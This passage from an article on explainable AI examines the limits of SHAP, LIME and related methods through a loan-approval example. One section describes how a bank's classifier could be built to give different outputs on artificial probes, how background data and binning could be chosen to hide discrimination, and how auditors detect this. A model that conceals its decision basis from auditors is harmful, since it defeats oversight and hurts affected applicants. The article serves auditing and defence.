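| This change would alter the result | An estimate for small changes, under the same conditions | No | A prediction, if the change moves the case to a rule with another label |
| The model ignores this feature | A hint, if the coefficient is zero for many cases | A hint, if the value is zero for many cases | No |
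| This factor matters in the world | No | No | No |

For the first three, it is usually better to query the model directly.

### Needed, enough or neither

Our applicant needed both a stable income and low debt, because changing either answer leads to a refusal. The two together were also enough, since the model approves everyone who has both.

For an applicant who has debt and no steady job, either problem alone is enough for a refusal, so neither one was necessary for it. Paying off the debt leaves the score at 0.1. Finding a steady job instead raises it to 0.3, which is still a refusal. Only both changes together raise it to 0.9.

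SHAP gives this applicant −0.175 for income and −0.075 for debt, and LIME at its default width gives about −0.46 and −0.26. Someone reading either explanation would expect paying off the debt to help at least a little. MUSE's rules on income and debt are more useful here because they list approval only for people with good answers on both.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines these ideas precisely using logic. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing them at the case's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. For our approved applicant, income and debt are relevant and homeowner is not.

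### An irrelevant feature that gets all the credit

Létoffé and colleagues use a model with two yes-or-no features to show that SHAP can score an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. The model returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1.

We want to explain the case where both features are 1, so the output is 1. Here x₁ is sufficient by itself, and x₂ is irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally common, the coalitions have these values:

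| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 |

Learning x₁ first raises the estimate by 1/4, and learning it second lowers the estimate by 1/4, so its SHAP value is 0. Learning x₂ first adds 1/2, and learning it second adds nothing, so its SHAP value is 1/4. SHAP therefore gives all the credit to x₂, even though only x₁ affects the result.

LIME has the same problem. At its default width for two columns, it gives x₁ a coefficient of about 0.28 and x₂ about 0.78. At a width of about 0.67, the coefficient for x₁ is zero. A width of 0.5 is better but still gives x₂ a coefficient of 0.24. Both methods average over cases where x₁ = 0, and x₂ matters a lot in those cases.

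An exact zero requires two effects to cancel perfectly, which must be rare in real models. Credit for irrelevant features is much more common. In the loan model, low debt gets +0.075 for applicants without a stable income, although the lack of a stable income alone guarantees refusal. Létoffé and colleagues also describe the same fault in models with numeric features and no sudden jumps in output, so it isn't limited to yes-or-no questions.

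### Scores based on sufficient sets

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function with one that gives a coalition 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In their example, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. For our approved applicant, income and debt each get 1/2, and homeowner gets 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, also attributes the problem to SHAP's usual value function and not to Shapley values themselves.

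The corrected scores always add up to 1 and are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. Income and debt get equal scores even though losing the stable income would lower our applicant's output by 0.8 and losing the low debt would lower it by 0.6.

If the output is a number, the user also has to decide how large a change counts. With a tolerance of 0.5, income and debt each get 1/2. With a tolerance of 0.7, a stable income is sufficient by itself, because the score can't fall below 0.3. Income then gets 1 and debt gets 0.

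The corrected scores also take a lot of computation. To confirm by querying alone that ten of 30 yes-or-no features are sufficient, we would have to try every combination of the other 20, about a million queries for one coalition. Quicker methods exist for some kinds of model, but they require access to the model's workings.

Létoffé and colleagues report that no known algorithm computes the exact scores in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, although *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* had described some families of classifiers as tractable. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that scores which respect relevance should be hard to compute even for one class of logical circuits, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Computing them may still be feasible in practice, because modern software routinely solves large problems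 that are hard in theory, as Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*.

The group's tool, nuSHAP, estimates the scores by sampling. For complex models, it uses only a sample of cases to check whether a coalition is sufficient. This makes it fast, and it took between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds on ten tabular datasets, while SHAP took from almost no time to 28 seconds.

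But checking only a sample brings back the problem of correlated features. Among the bank's 100 applicants, income and homeowner together are just as sufficient as income and debt. If nuSHAP used those applicants as its sample, the exact scores would be 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for debt and homeowner, so homeowner would again get credit even though the model doesn't use it.

Exact numeric values cause the same problem here as for conditional SHAP values. If nobody else in the sample has our applicant's exact income, income counts as sufficient only because the sample contains no counterexample.

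Létoffé and colleagues also compared the top five features from SHAP and nuSHAP, using a score that is 1 when the rankings match. The average was 0 for images of handwritten digits and 0.84 for a dataset about iris flowers. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which is hard to reconcile with 0.84. Low agreement doesn't show which tool is right, because the two measure different things.

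### What remains of the criticism

SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average among the features, and is not meant to find sufficient features. In the counterexample, the output is 1/4 above average. Someone who learned only that x₂ = 1 would correctly raise their estimate, while learning x₁ would move it up or down depending on the order in which the features are learned. The SHAP values divide that 1/4 correctly.

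*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply, arguing that it would be mystifying if the numbers had some other meaning that didn't mislead decision-makers. It also quotes an early justification of Shapley values, which said that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get zero. The Shapley formula guarantees only that a feature gets zero if it adds nothing to *any* coalition. In the counterexample, x₂ adds 1/2 to the empty coalition, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

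There seems to be no detailed published reply from outside the group. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) says that the NeurIPS conference rejected it, but other journals and conferences have since published versions of the argument. Létoffé and colleagues quote one defence of SHAP, which is that leading journals have published work using it and that it has more than 34,000 citations. They reasonably reply that popularity can't establish rigour.

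The critics call a SHAP value "misleading" whenever it fails to match relevance, but people who use SHAP for other purposes needn't accept that definition. SHAP helped to find a real fault in a hospital's records, whether or not the values matched relevance. But the criticism does rule out two common readings of a single explanation: that a feature with a value of zero made no difference to the result, and that the feature with the largest value decided it.

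### What "no better than random guessing" means

For a numeric feature, people often want to know whether a higher or lower value would help. Suppose two banks score applicants on income alone, and half of each bank's applicants earn 10,000 while the other half earn 50,000. A new applicant earns 30,000.

| Income | Score at bank A | Score at bank B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 29,000 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
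| **30,000** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| 31,000 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 50,000 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The average score is 0.4 at both banks, so income gets a SHAP value of +0.1 at both. But earning slightly more would raise the applicant's score at bank A and lower it at bank B. The applicant can't tell from the SHAP value alone whether slightly more income would help.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can happen with any two kinds of behaviour near the explained case. Their theorem has three main conditions:

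- The attribution method is *complete* and *linear*. Complete is another name for local accuracy, the exact sum that SHAP guarantees. Linear means that if the model just adds up separate effects of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own effect.
- The feature is numeric, and the background data include values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a rich class. For any behaviour near the case, the class must include models that behave that way there and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough.

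The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. It doesn't cover LIME, which isn't complete, or MUSE, which doesn't produce attributions. It also doesn't apply to the loan model, because each of the model's features has only two values.

Suppose someone uses the SHAP value for income to decide whether a model's score rises or falls with income. Bilodeau and colleagues consider how often this person is right in two worst cases: the hardest model whose score rises and the hardest model whose score falls. They prove that the two rates can't add up to more than 1, however the person interprets the SHAP value. Tossing a coin (0.5 and 0.5) and always answering "falls" (0 and 1) both reach that total, so no way of interpreting the SHAP value can beat them on this measure.

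This is a worst-case statement, so it doesn't mean that SHAP gives the wrong sign half the time on real models. However, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for one family of very simple formulas with a single feature, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time.

Experiments with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets tested whether an explanation could be used to tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if small changes in the feature mattered much. SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost all of the tests.

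The first task treated a high SHAP value as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. This reading fails even for a linear model, as the earlier example of a below-average income showed. People do read SHAP values this way, and the experiment is good evidence against doing so, but the theorem is stronger because it covers every possible reading.

LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but not on images. However, Bilodeau and colleagues drew LIME's probes from a small area around each case. The LIME package draws them from the whole range of the data by default, so the default settings may not give the same results.

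For a linear model, a reader can work out the effect of changing a feature from the feature's SHAP value and its distance from the average, but they could also just read the model's coefficients. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) argues that explanation methods in general have guarantees mostly in simple settings where nobody needs an explanation. But attribution can fail even for simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can't represent some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups can.

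### Asking the model directly

The applicant who earns 30,000 can settle the question with one query that changes the income to 31,000. This tests only the change the applicant cares about, whereas a SHAP value also reflects the model's behaviour for people earning 10,000 and 50,000.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach. To find out whether a feature has any effect within a certain range, we enter n random values from that range and see whether the output moves. The test never reports an effect that doesn't exist, and its chance of detecting a real one is

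1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, δ is the size of the range, and L is the most that the output can change per unit of the feature. If L is 1, five queries have a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.01 within a range of 0.05.

The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the same precision takes about 20,000 queries. That is feasible for a fast model, but 30 or 40 features would be infeasible without knowing more about the model.

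The guarantee also requires a value for L, which users of a black box rarely know. Without it, they can still report the change they tested and its result, for example "raising income from 30,000 to 31,000, with everything else unchanged, raised the score by 0.01". That result doesn't show what the score would be at 40,000.

Changing one feature at a time can miss combinations of changes that would get an applicant approved. For the person with high debt and no stable income, no single change leads to an approval, so the bank should also try pairs of changes. When there are too many features to test them all, it can use LIME, SHAP or MUSE to choose which to try first.

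### Whether the model ignores a feature

An explanation of one applicant's score can't establish that the model ignores a feature. For example, debt doesn't affect the score of anyone without a stable income, but the model does use it to score other applicants.

Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example of the mistake. Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study the eligibility rules for cancer trials, and took a value close to zero to mean that the rule had no effect on the trial's survival results.

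Zeros across many cases are better evidence that the model ignores a feature than a zero in one case. In the counterexample, x₁ has a SHAP value of 0 when both features are 1, but +0.5 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Comparing the two explanations shows that the model uses x₁.

It is easier to show that a model uses a feature than that it doesn't. If an exact marginal SHAP value is nonzero, the model must use that feature for some inputs, because a feature that never changes the output adds nothing to any coalition. A LIME coefficient supports the same conclusion if it is clearly larger than its sampling error. Conditional SHAP values and MUSE's rules don't support it, because both can include features the model doesn't use, such as homeowner.

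Querying every combination of answers settles the question for the loan model, but a model with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion combinations, so an auditor can test only some of them. A useful report would be "we changed the homeowner answer for all 100 applicants, and no score moved". This is a narrower claim than "the model ignores home ownership", and it doesn't rule out that the model uses another feature as a stand-in for home ownership.

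### From the model to the world

Queries to a loan model reveal only what the model does, so they can't show why people repay loans. Yet researchers often use explanations of models as evidence about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. Some used SHAP to conclude which smartphone features customers prefer, or what satisfies hotel guests.

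The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other 125. A language model helped classify the papers, and people settled the cases where its classifications differed from those of the human reviewers. Some classifications must have been debatable, since they can depend on whether the wording is "customers prefer" or "the model predicts".

Wang and colleagues then tested whether such conclusions would be correct. They generated 81 artificial datasets of 5,000 cases each, varying the number of features, the correlations, and the number of curved effects and interactions in the true formula. For each dataset, they tried several kinds of model, kept the one that predicted best, and explained it with SHAP and LIME.

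They measured *direction alignment*, which is how often an explanation correctly indicates whether raising or lowering a feature would raise the true outcome. For SHAP, they compared the feature's SHAP value before and after the change, which avoids the problem with below-average incomes in Bilodeau and colleagues' test. They also measured *strength alignment*, which compares the ranking of features in explanations of the fitted model with the ranking the same method gives for the true formula.

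The strength measure makes this a better test than the Bank of England staff simulation, which compared explanations with the weights in the formula. A model that had learned the true formula perfectly would have perfect strength alignment, apart from sampling error. A low score therefore means that the model learned something other than the true formula, and a more faithful explanation of that model wouldn't help.

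The explanations were often reasonable on average. They matched the truth well only when the model predicted accurately, and even then some were far from it. Correlation between features reduced their accuracy the most, while curved effects and interactions mattered little in practice.

Researchers with real data don't know the true formula, so Wang and colleagues looked for a warning sign that doesn't require it. They found that explanations were closer to the truth when equally accurate models had similar explanations, especially for the ranking of features. Similarity between the models' predictions was less informative. For example, the debt and homeowner versions of the loan model make the same predictions for all 100 applicants but have different marginal SHAP values, which should make the bank cautious.

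Agreement is weaker evidence about causes. The artificial outcomes depended only on features in the dataset, plus noise, but real repayment also depends on things banks don't record. Suppose cautious people both avoid debt and repay their loans. Every accurate model might then rely heavily on debt, even if paying off a debt doesn't make a person more likely to repay a loan.

Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods. For example, a bank that suspects debt causes missed payments could offer a randomly chosen half of its borrowers help paying off their debts, then compare how many in each half repay the bank.

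## Checking whether the explanation could have been manipulated

So far we have assumed that whoever runs LIME, SHAP or MUSE wants an accurate explanation. A refused applicant can't assume this of the bank, which supplies the explanation and wants the refusal to look fair. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows that a classifier can decide on race or gender alone and still get innocuous-looking explanations from LIME and SHAP.

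### Evidence from people who don't exist

LIME and marginal SHAP assume that the model treats artificial inputs the way it treats real cases. Suppose the law forbids the bank to consider home ownership, and an applicant wants to know whether the bank considers it anyway. The bank could be using either the original formula or the version that replaces debt with homeowner. Each of the 100 real applicants gets the same score from both formulas.

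The formulas differ only for renters with a stable income and low debt and for homeowners with a stable income and high debt, and the bank has no applicants of either kind. Yet marginal SHAP gives our approved applicant's home ownership a score of 0 under one formula and 0.225 under the other, and LIME at its default width gives it 0 or 0.34, depending on the formula. Everything these methods show about how the model uses home ownership comes from its outputs for invented applicants of these two kinds.

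The bank's answers to the probes are good evidence if it computes them with the formula it uses for everyone else. But no customer would notice if it used a different formula for the probes, and an accuracy test on real applicants wouldn't show it either. The probes can also be very unlike real cases. When Slack and colleagues plotted defendants' records alongside LIME-style probes made from them, the two sets were spread out very differently.

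MUSE labels only real cases, so it doesn't depend on this assumption. The bank could still influence its rules through the settings.

### Settings the bank controls

Consider the applicant with a stable income and high debt, who scored 0.3. The bank refused the loan because of the debt. The marginal SHAP values depend on whom the bank compares this person with:

| Background data | Average score | Income | Debt |
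|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 applicants | 0.35 | +0.175 | −0.225 |
| The 50 with a stable income | 0.6 | 0 | −0.3 |
| The 50 with high debt | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0 |

Each row is calculated correctly and adds up to exactly 0.3. But debt is missing from the last one, so an applicant who saw only that row wouldn't know why the bank said no. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with two groups of people. Using everyone as the background instead of one group moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another.

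An auditor can take most of these choices out of the bank's hands:

| The bank's choice | What it can do in the loan example | What the auditor should fix or demand |
|---|---|---|
| Background data | Remove debt from a refusal caused by debt | A random sample of all recent applicants, the same for every explanation |
| Coding and bins | Move debt's fixed-baseline SHAP value from 0.3 to 0 | The inputs exactly as the model received them, with every category and bin edge |
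| LIME's kernel width | Give low debt 0.52 or 0.10 for the approved applicant | Several widths, chosen in advance, with the R² for each |
| Shapley variant | Give home ownership 0 or 0.10 | A variant named in advance, and both marginal and conditional values where features are correlated |
| Number of runs | Put debt above income, or income above debt | A random seed chosen by the auditor, and the results of every run |
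| MUSE's candidate conditions | Keep home ownership out of the rules | The full list of candidates, and a rerun that includes every input to the model |

The bank can run the explanation repeatedly and keep the result it likes. If 1 in 20 random background samples ranks debt above income for our approved applicant, a bank that tried 20 samples would have a 64% chance of getting that ranking at least once. The applicant would see only the chart the bank chose, and nothing in it would be wrong.

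Leaving out a candidate condition may not lower MUSE's fidelity. If the bank's model used home ownership but only income and debt were candidates, the rules would still match all 100 labels (the perfect-fidelity problem again). A high frequency threshold can also exclude a condition that applies to few people. The auditor should therefore check the list of candidate conditions and set the threshold.

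### How much binning can change

The way features are coded deserves more attention than it gets, because data teams group ages and merge categories for ordinary reasons. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured how such choices affect SHAP explanations, using census data from Virginia. For one person, sorting ages into 12 equal-width bins while keeping the model fixed moved age from first to fifth in the SHAP ranking and reduced the size of its SHAP value from 0.99 to 0.37.

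When they retrained the model on binned ages, age moved by as many as 20 places for some people. Where it had been the most important feature, it often dropped by three to five. (The income data have only eight features. A move of 20 places is possible because the researchers turned each category, such as each occupation, into a separate feature.)

Merging racial categories had an even larger effect. In data on public health insurance, putting White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race to nearly zero. For 98% of people, the SHAP values still added up to the original decision, so checking the sums would have revealed little wrong.

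In Patel's results, age's share of the total attribution typically moved by only about five percentage points, even with three wide bins. This is compatible with the other paper's shift of 20 places, which is an extreme case. An applicant has reason to worry about extreme cases, because a bank that wanted to hide something could look for them.

Checking that the model's decisions stay the same doesn't help much in detecting manipulation. In Patel's study, between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bins, kept the same predicted class but had a larger change in age's SHAP value than almost any seen between ordinary runs. He also proves that binning ages before they enter a fixed model gives the same KernelSHAP explanation as using the original model with rounded ages for both the person being explained and the background people. The explanation given to a 30-year-old applicant could therefore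 be for the score of someone aged 29.2. The auditor should compare the explained inputs and output with those on file.

### Defences

One defence is to avoid testing the model on unrealistic inputs. Conditional SHAP never runs the loan model on impossible applicants, so the bank cannot change the SHAP values by changing the model's output for them. Treating debt and homeowner as one feature has the same advantage.

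For the same reason, the applicant can't use these explanations to find out which of the two formulas the bank uses, so this protection leaves the applicant's question unanswered. Cickovic and Serafino also consider conditional and causal SHAP too resource-intensive and fragile for routine use with many features.

Other methods keep artificial probes but make them more realistic. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes "knockoffs" as an effective defence for SHAP. These are artificial values that fill in absent features and are built to preserve the correlations in the data. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) describes two more methods that reduce the problem. Neighborhood SHAP compares a person with similar people, but it is unclear whether it keeps SHAP's guarantees. CLIME, a version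 of LIME, restricts the probes with rules that experts have to write by hand, and it works only on discrete data.

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) combines LIME and SHAP by multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The paper tested this on reoffending data, using models that varied in how accurately they distinguished probes from real cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the accuracy of the combined explanations stayed above 0.8 until the models' score for recognising probes reached about 0.75. Beyond that, it fell more gradually than LIME's.

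That is a modest gain, and nobody built a model specifically to deceive the combination, as Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't test how well SHLIME explains models that weren't built to deceive. Multiplying the scores is a problem for those models because two negative scores give a positive product. For the applicant with neither a stable income nor low debt, LIME gives income about −0.46 and SHAP gives it −0.175. The product is +0.08, so the lack of a stable income appears to count in the applicant's favour.

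### Detecting a model that treats probes differently

Carmichael and Scheirer instead look for signs that a model behaves differently on probes. The auditor collects real cases, gets the model's label for each, and then checks whether the label of each new input fits its neighbours. The score is

distance to neighbours with another label / (that distance + distance to neighbours with the same label)

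If the model approves a probe whose approved neighbours are at a distance of 1 and whose refused neighbours are at a distance of 3, the score is 0.75. A low score means the probe is closer to cases with the opposite label. The auditor compares the probes' scores with those of real cases, and a large gap suggests that someone built the model to conceal how it decides real cases.

| Data | LIME, honest model | LIME, deceptive models | SHAP, honest model | SHAP, deceptive models |
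|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20–0.25 |
| German credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Violent crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12–0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 flags every deceptive model and no honest one. For LIME, the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. The researchers could find this range because they knew which models were honest. An auditor with a single bank's model doesn't know this, so they couldn't interpret a gap of 0.11 or 0.12 from LIME's probes.

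An auditor can also use the same scores to improve the explanation, by discarding suspicious probes and drawing replacements. On the reoffending data, one deceptive model had reduced the correlation between LIME's ranking and the features the model actually used to 0.10. Filtering raised it to 0.31, the same as for the honest model. The method also needs few real cases, and worked almost as well when the auditor had only a tenth of the data.

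The test would not distinguish our two loan formulas, however. A renter with a stable income and low debt is as far from the 25 approved applicants as from the 25 refused applicants with a stable income, so the score is 0.5 whether the model approves or refuses this imaginary renter. Passing the test therefore isn't evidence that a model ignores home ownership. Failing it doesn't prove manipulation either, because a model that wasn't designed to deceive can also produce odd outputs for inputs unlike its training data.

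### Comparing outcomes between groups

An auditor checking for discrimination can start with a list of real decisions. The bank approved 25 of the 50 homeowners who applied and none of the 50 other applicants. This comparison needs two columns of data, the decision and the group, and no probes, kernel widths or background data. The bank can't improve the result by giving special answers to artificial inputs.

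Comparing decisions about the two groups would have exposed the classifiers that Slack and colleagues used. On real cases, the classifiers gave everyone in one group the same result and everyone in the other group the opposite result.

Comparing a model's outputs between groups can also reveal differences by an attribute that isn't an input. Cickovic and Serafino recall the 2019 Apple Card case, in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input. SHAP can't assign a contribution to a feature that isn't in the model, but the credit limits of men and women can still be compared.

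The auditor needs enough people in each group for this count. With 50 in each group and about half of them approved, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 20 percentage points. The auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group, and should take the decisions from the bank's complete records, not from a selection the bank prepared.

A gap gives the bank something specific to justify, but it doesn't show how the gap came about. The two loan formulas produce the same 50-point gap between homeowners and others, and we can't compare only people with the same debt because debt and home ownership always go together here. Bordt and colleagues suggest also measuring *equal opportunity*, which compares approval rates among the people who would repay. That is harder for loans because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

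The bank could show the auditor a different model from the one it uses. If the auditor can query the model, resubmitting some past applications and comparing the results with the recorded decisions can help detect this.

### When the bank and the applicant want different things

Bordt and colleagues argue that choosing better settings can't fix these problems. They distinguish cooperative situations, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a customer contesting a bank's refusal. Everyone in a cooperative situation wants the most informative explanation, but the bank wants one that is hard to challenge. It can choose among many explanations because a complicated model has no single correct one.

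Their experiments show how wide the choice is. Four methods ranked the features of the same income model differently for the same person. A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of diabetes predictions, but could have quite different SHAP explanations even for a patient on whom they agreed. For breast cancer data, the SHAP charts of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of one trained on random labels, so the chart alone doesn't show whether the model learned anything.

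The argument continues that checking whether an explanation has anything to do with the model requires access to the model. An examiner who has that access can test the model's decisions directly and doesn't need the bank's explanation.

A regulator could prescribe the method and its settings. Bordt and colleagues object that often no single setting is uniquely reasonable, and that the bank would still choose the model. They are right, but not every conclusion is arbitrary. For our approved applicant, income gets 0.325 or 0.35 under the marginal, conditional and causal variants, while home ownership ranges from 0 to 0.10. An auditor who asks for the whole range can rely on the income result and disregard the one for home ownership.

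Explanations may also make direct testing more efficient. *XAudit* (2022) found that they usually significantly reduced the number of queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature. *Counterfactual* explanations, which describe a change that would reverse the decision, helped most. But the study covered linear classifiers and decision trees, and didn't use LIME or SHAP.

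An applicant without access to the model can also hold the bank to a counterfactual such as "You would have got the loan with low debt", but not to "debt contributed −0.225". The bank still chooses which counterfactual to give, though, and Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different ones for each person in a dataset on German borrowers.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) take the criticism further in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the models the bank might be using that give the applicant's known score. An explanation is *informative* if keeping only the models that also match it leaves a less complex set, where complexity measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels. By this definition, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. They conclude that without further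 assurances from the developer, current local explanations are "meaningless".

That word is too strong, because an explanation can rule out some models without making the remaining set less complex. Günther and colleagues have a separate term for this, *non-trivial*. An exact marginal SHAP value of 0.225 for home ownership would prove that the bank's model uses it, which is what the applicant wanted to know. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) also overstates the case when it says that such explanations have no formal relationship to the process that produced the decision. In practice, though, a bank that wants to hide its model's use of home ownership won't volunteer that value.

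One useful demand suggested by the theory is that a bank disclose how deep its decision trees are, or how far its explanation remains valid for people similar to the applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that such assurances can make some explanations informative. They doubt that local explanations without them would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation.

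### Using a model that people can read

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Günther and colleagues report that she considered post hoc explanations "misleading and often wrong". If the bank published its loan formula, a refused applicant could see that it contains no term for home ownership and recalculate the score. This check would use no background data that the bank could choose and no probes that its model could treat differently.

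The usual objection to a simple model is that it may predict less accurately, so the bank would wrongly refuse more people or give more people loans they can't repay. Whether a simple model is less accurate depends on the data, and a bank can find out by building both kinds of model and comparing them on the same held-out applicants. It seems reasonable to expect a bank to show how much accuracy it would lose before claiming it needs a black box.

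A second reply is that readable models haven't been tested in adversarial situations either. Bordt and colleagues expect them to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research on this. Even with a readable model, the bank would still choose the training data, the features and the formula. In our example, it could publish the formula with debt instead of the one with home ownership. That formula would truthfully describe how the bank makes decisions, but the gap in approvals between homeowners and everyone else would still be 50 points.

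## What explanations do to the people who read them

An explanation can match the model, stay the same from run to run, and still not help the person who reads it. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare people who see the explanation with people who see only the model's output.

### Eight kinds of SHAP value and 37 reviewers

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues made this comparison for eight variants of SHAP. Their 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, which covered card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and high-risk pregnancies. For every case, participants saw the model's risk score and the case's data. Except in control cases, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values and short reasons, such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and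 called the explanation clear or confusing.

The paper reports *odds ratios*, where 1 means no difference. The odds of a correct decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In the table, correctness and confidence are relative to the control cases, and clarity is relative to the average explanation. The 95% intervals in brackets are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

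| How the variant fills in absent features | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 (0.46–0.70) |
| Averages | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 (0.93–1.48) |
| Any value in the feature's range, all equally likely | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) |
| Marginal | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 (0.94–1.49) |
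| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
| Conditional | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 (0.98–1.54) |
| Values that would change the decision | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 (0.97–1.61) |
| Values from cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 (0.54–0.86) |

Every interval for correct decisions includes 1, so no variant reliably changed how often people were right. But the intervals are wide. For someone who gets 80% of cases right without an explanation, the interval runs from 68% to 81% with marginal SHAP and from 76% to 87% with the variant that draws each feature separately. The study is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from marginal SHAP, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from some variants or real harm from others.

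No variant of the explanations made the typical review faster either, and filling in zeros made it 16% slower. The model's score affected people's accuracy far more than the explanations did. People made many more mistakes when the score was far from the truth.

Confidence rose clearly for three variants and barely for a fourth. The paper's abstract says explanations "consistently increased decision confidence", which is a little strong, although all eight estimates are above 1. It also warns of *automation bias*, the habit of following a machine's advice too readily. Higher confidence with no gain in accuracy is a reason to worry about this bias, but counting how often people followed the model when it was wrong, with and without an explanation, would test for it more directly.

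Another reason to distrust the extra confidence is that the charts that raised it most were also the most likely to put the wrong feature first. To produce charts within milliseconds, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the SHAP values instead of calculating them for each case. For most variants, the networks' top feature matched that of KernelSHAP run on many samples 80% to 90% of the time. The match rate was 63% for conditional SHAP and 53% for the variant that uses decision-changing values, the two variants that raised confidence most.

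The usual quality metrics didn't predict what people thought of an explanation. Filling in zeros did best on the deletion test, but people found it the most confusing variant. The variant in the last row of the table did best on the insertion test and concentrated the credit on the fewest features, but people tended to find it confusing too. Across individual cases, none of the standard metrics was associated with higher clarity or confidence. People were less confident when a few features got most of the credit, which goes against the common advice to keep explanations short.

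The metrics are still useful for checking a ranking against the model, which a reader can't do from the chart, but they can't replace testing the explanations with readers.

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. They worked faster than the others and were about as accurate, but the paper doesn't report whether explanations affected them differently. On every dataset, most participants said they had no particular knowledge of the subject. People who know the subject well might benefit more from an explanation, because they can notice when a reason makes no sense.

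Five of the seven authors list Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection, as an employer. The main result does little to promote explanations in such a product, and the researchers have published the review data. But the company's needs shaped the study. For example, the researchers left out causal SHAP partly because it is too slow for live payments.

### Where explanations improve decisions

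Other experiments have found benefits, so it helps to look at many of them together. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026; XAI means explainable AI) combined 33 studies, from 27 articles, that measured how often people chose correctly between two options. The effects are in standard deviations, so if people's accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 would be one point.

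| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

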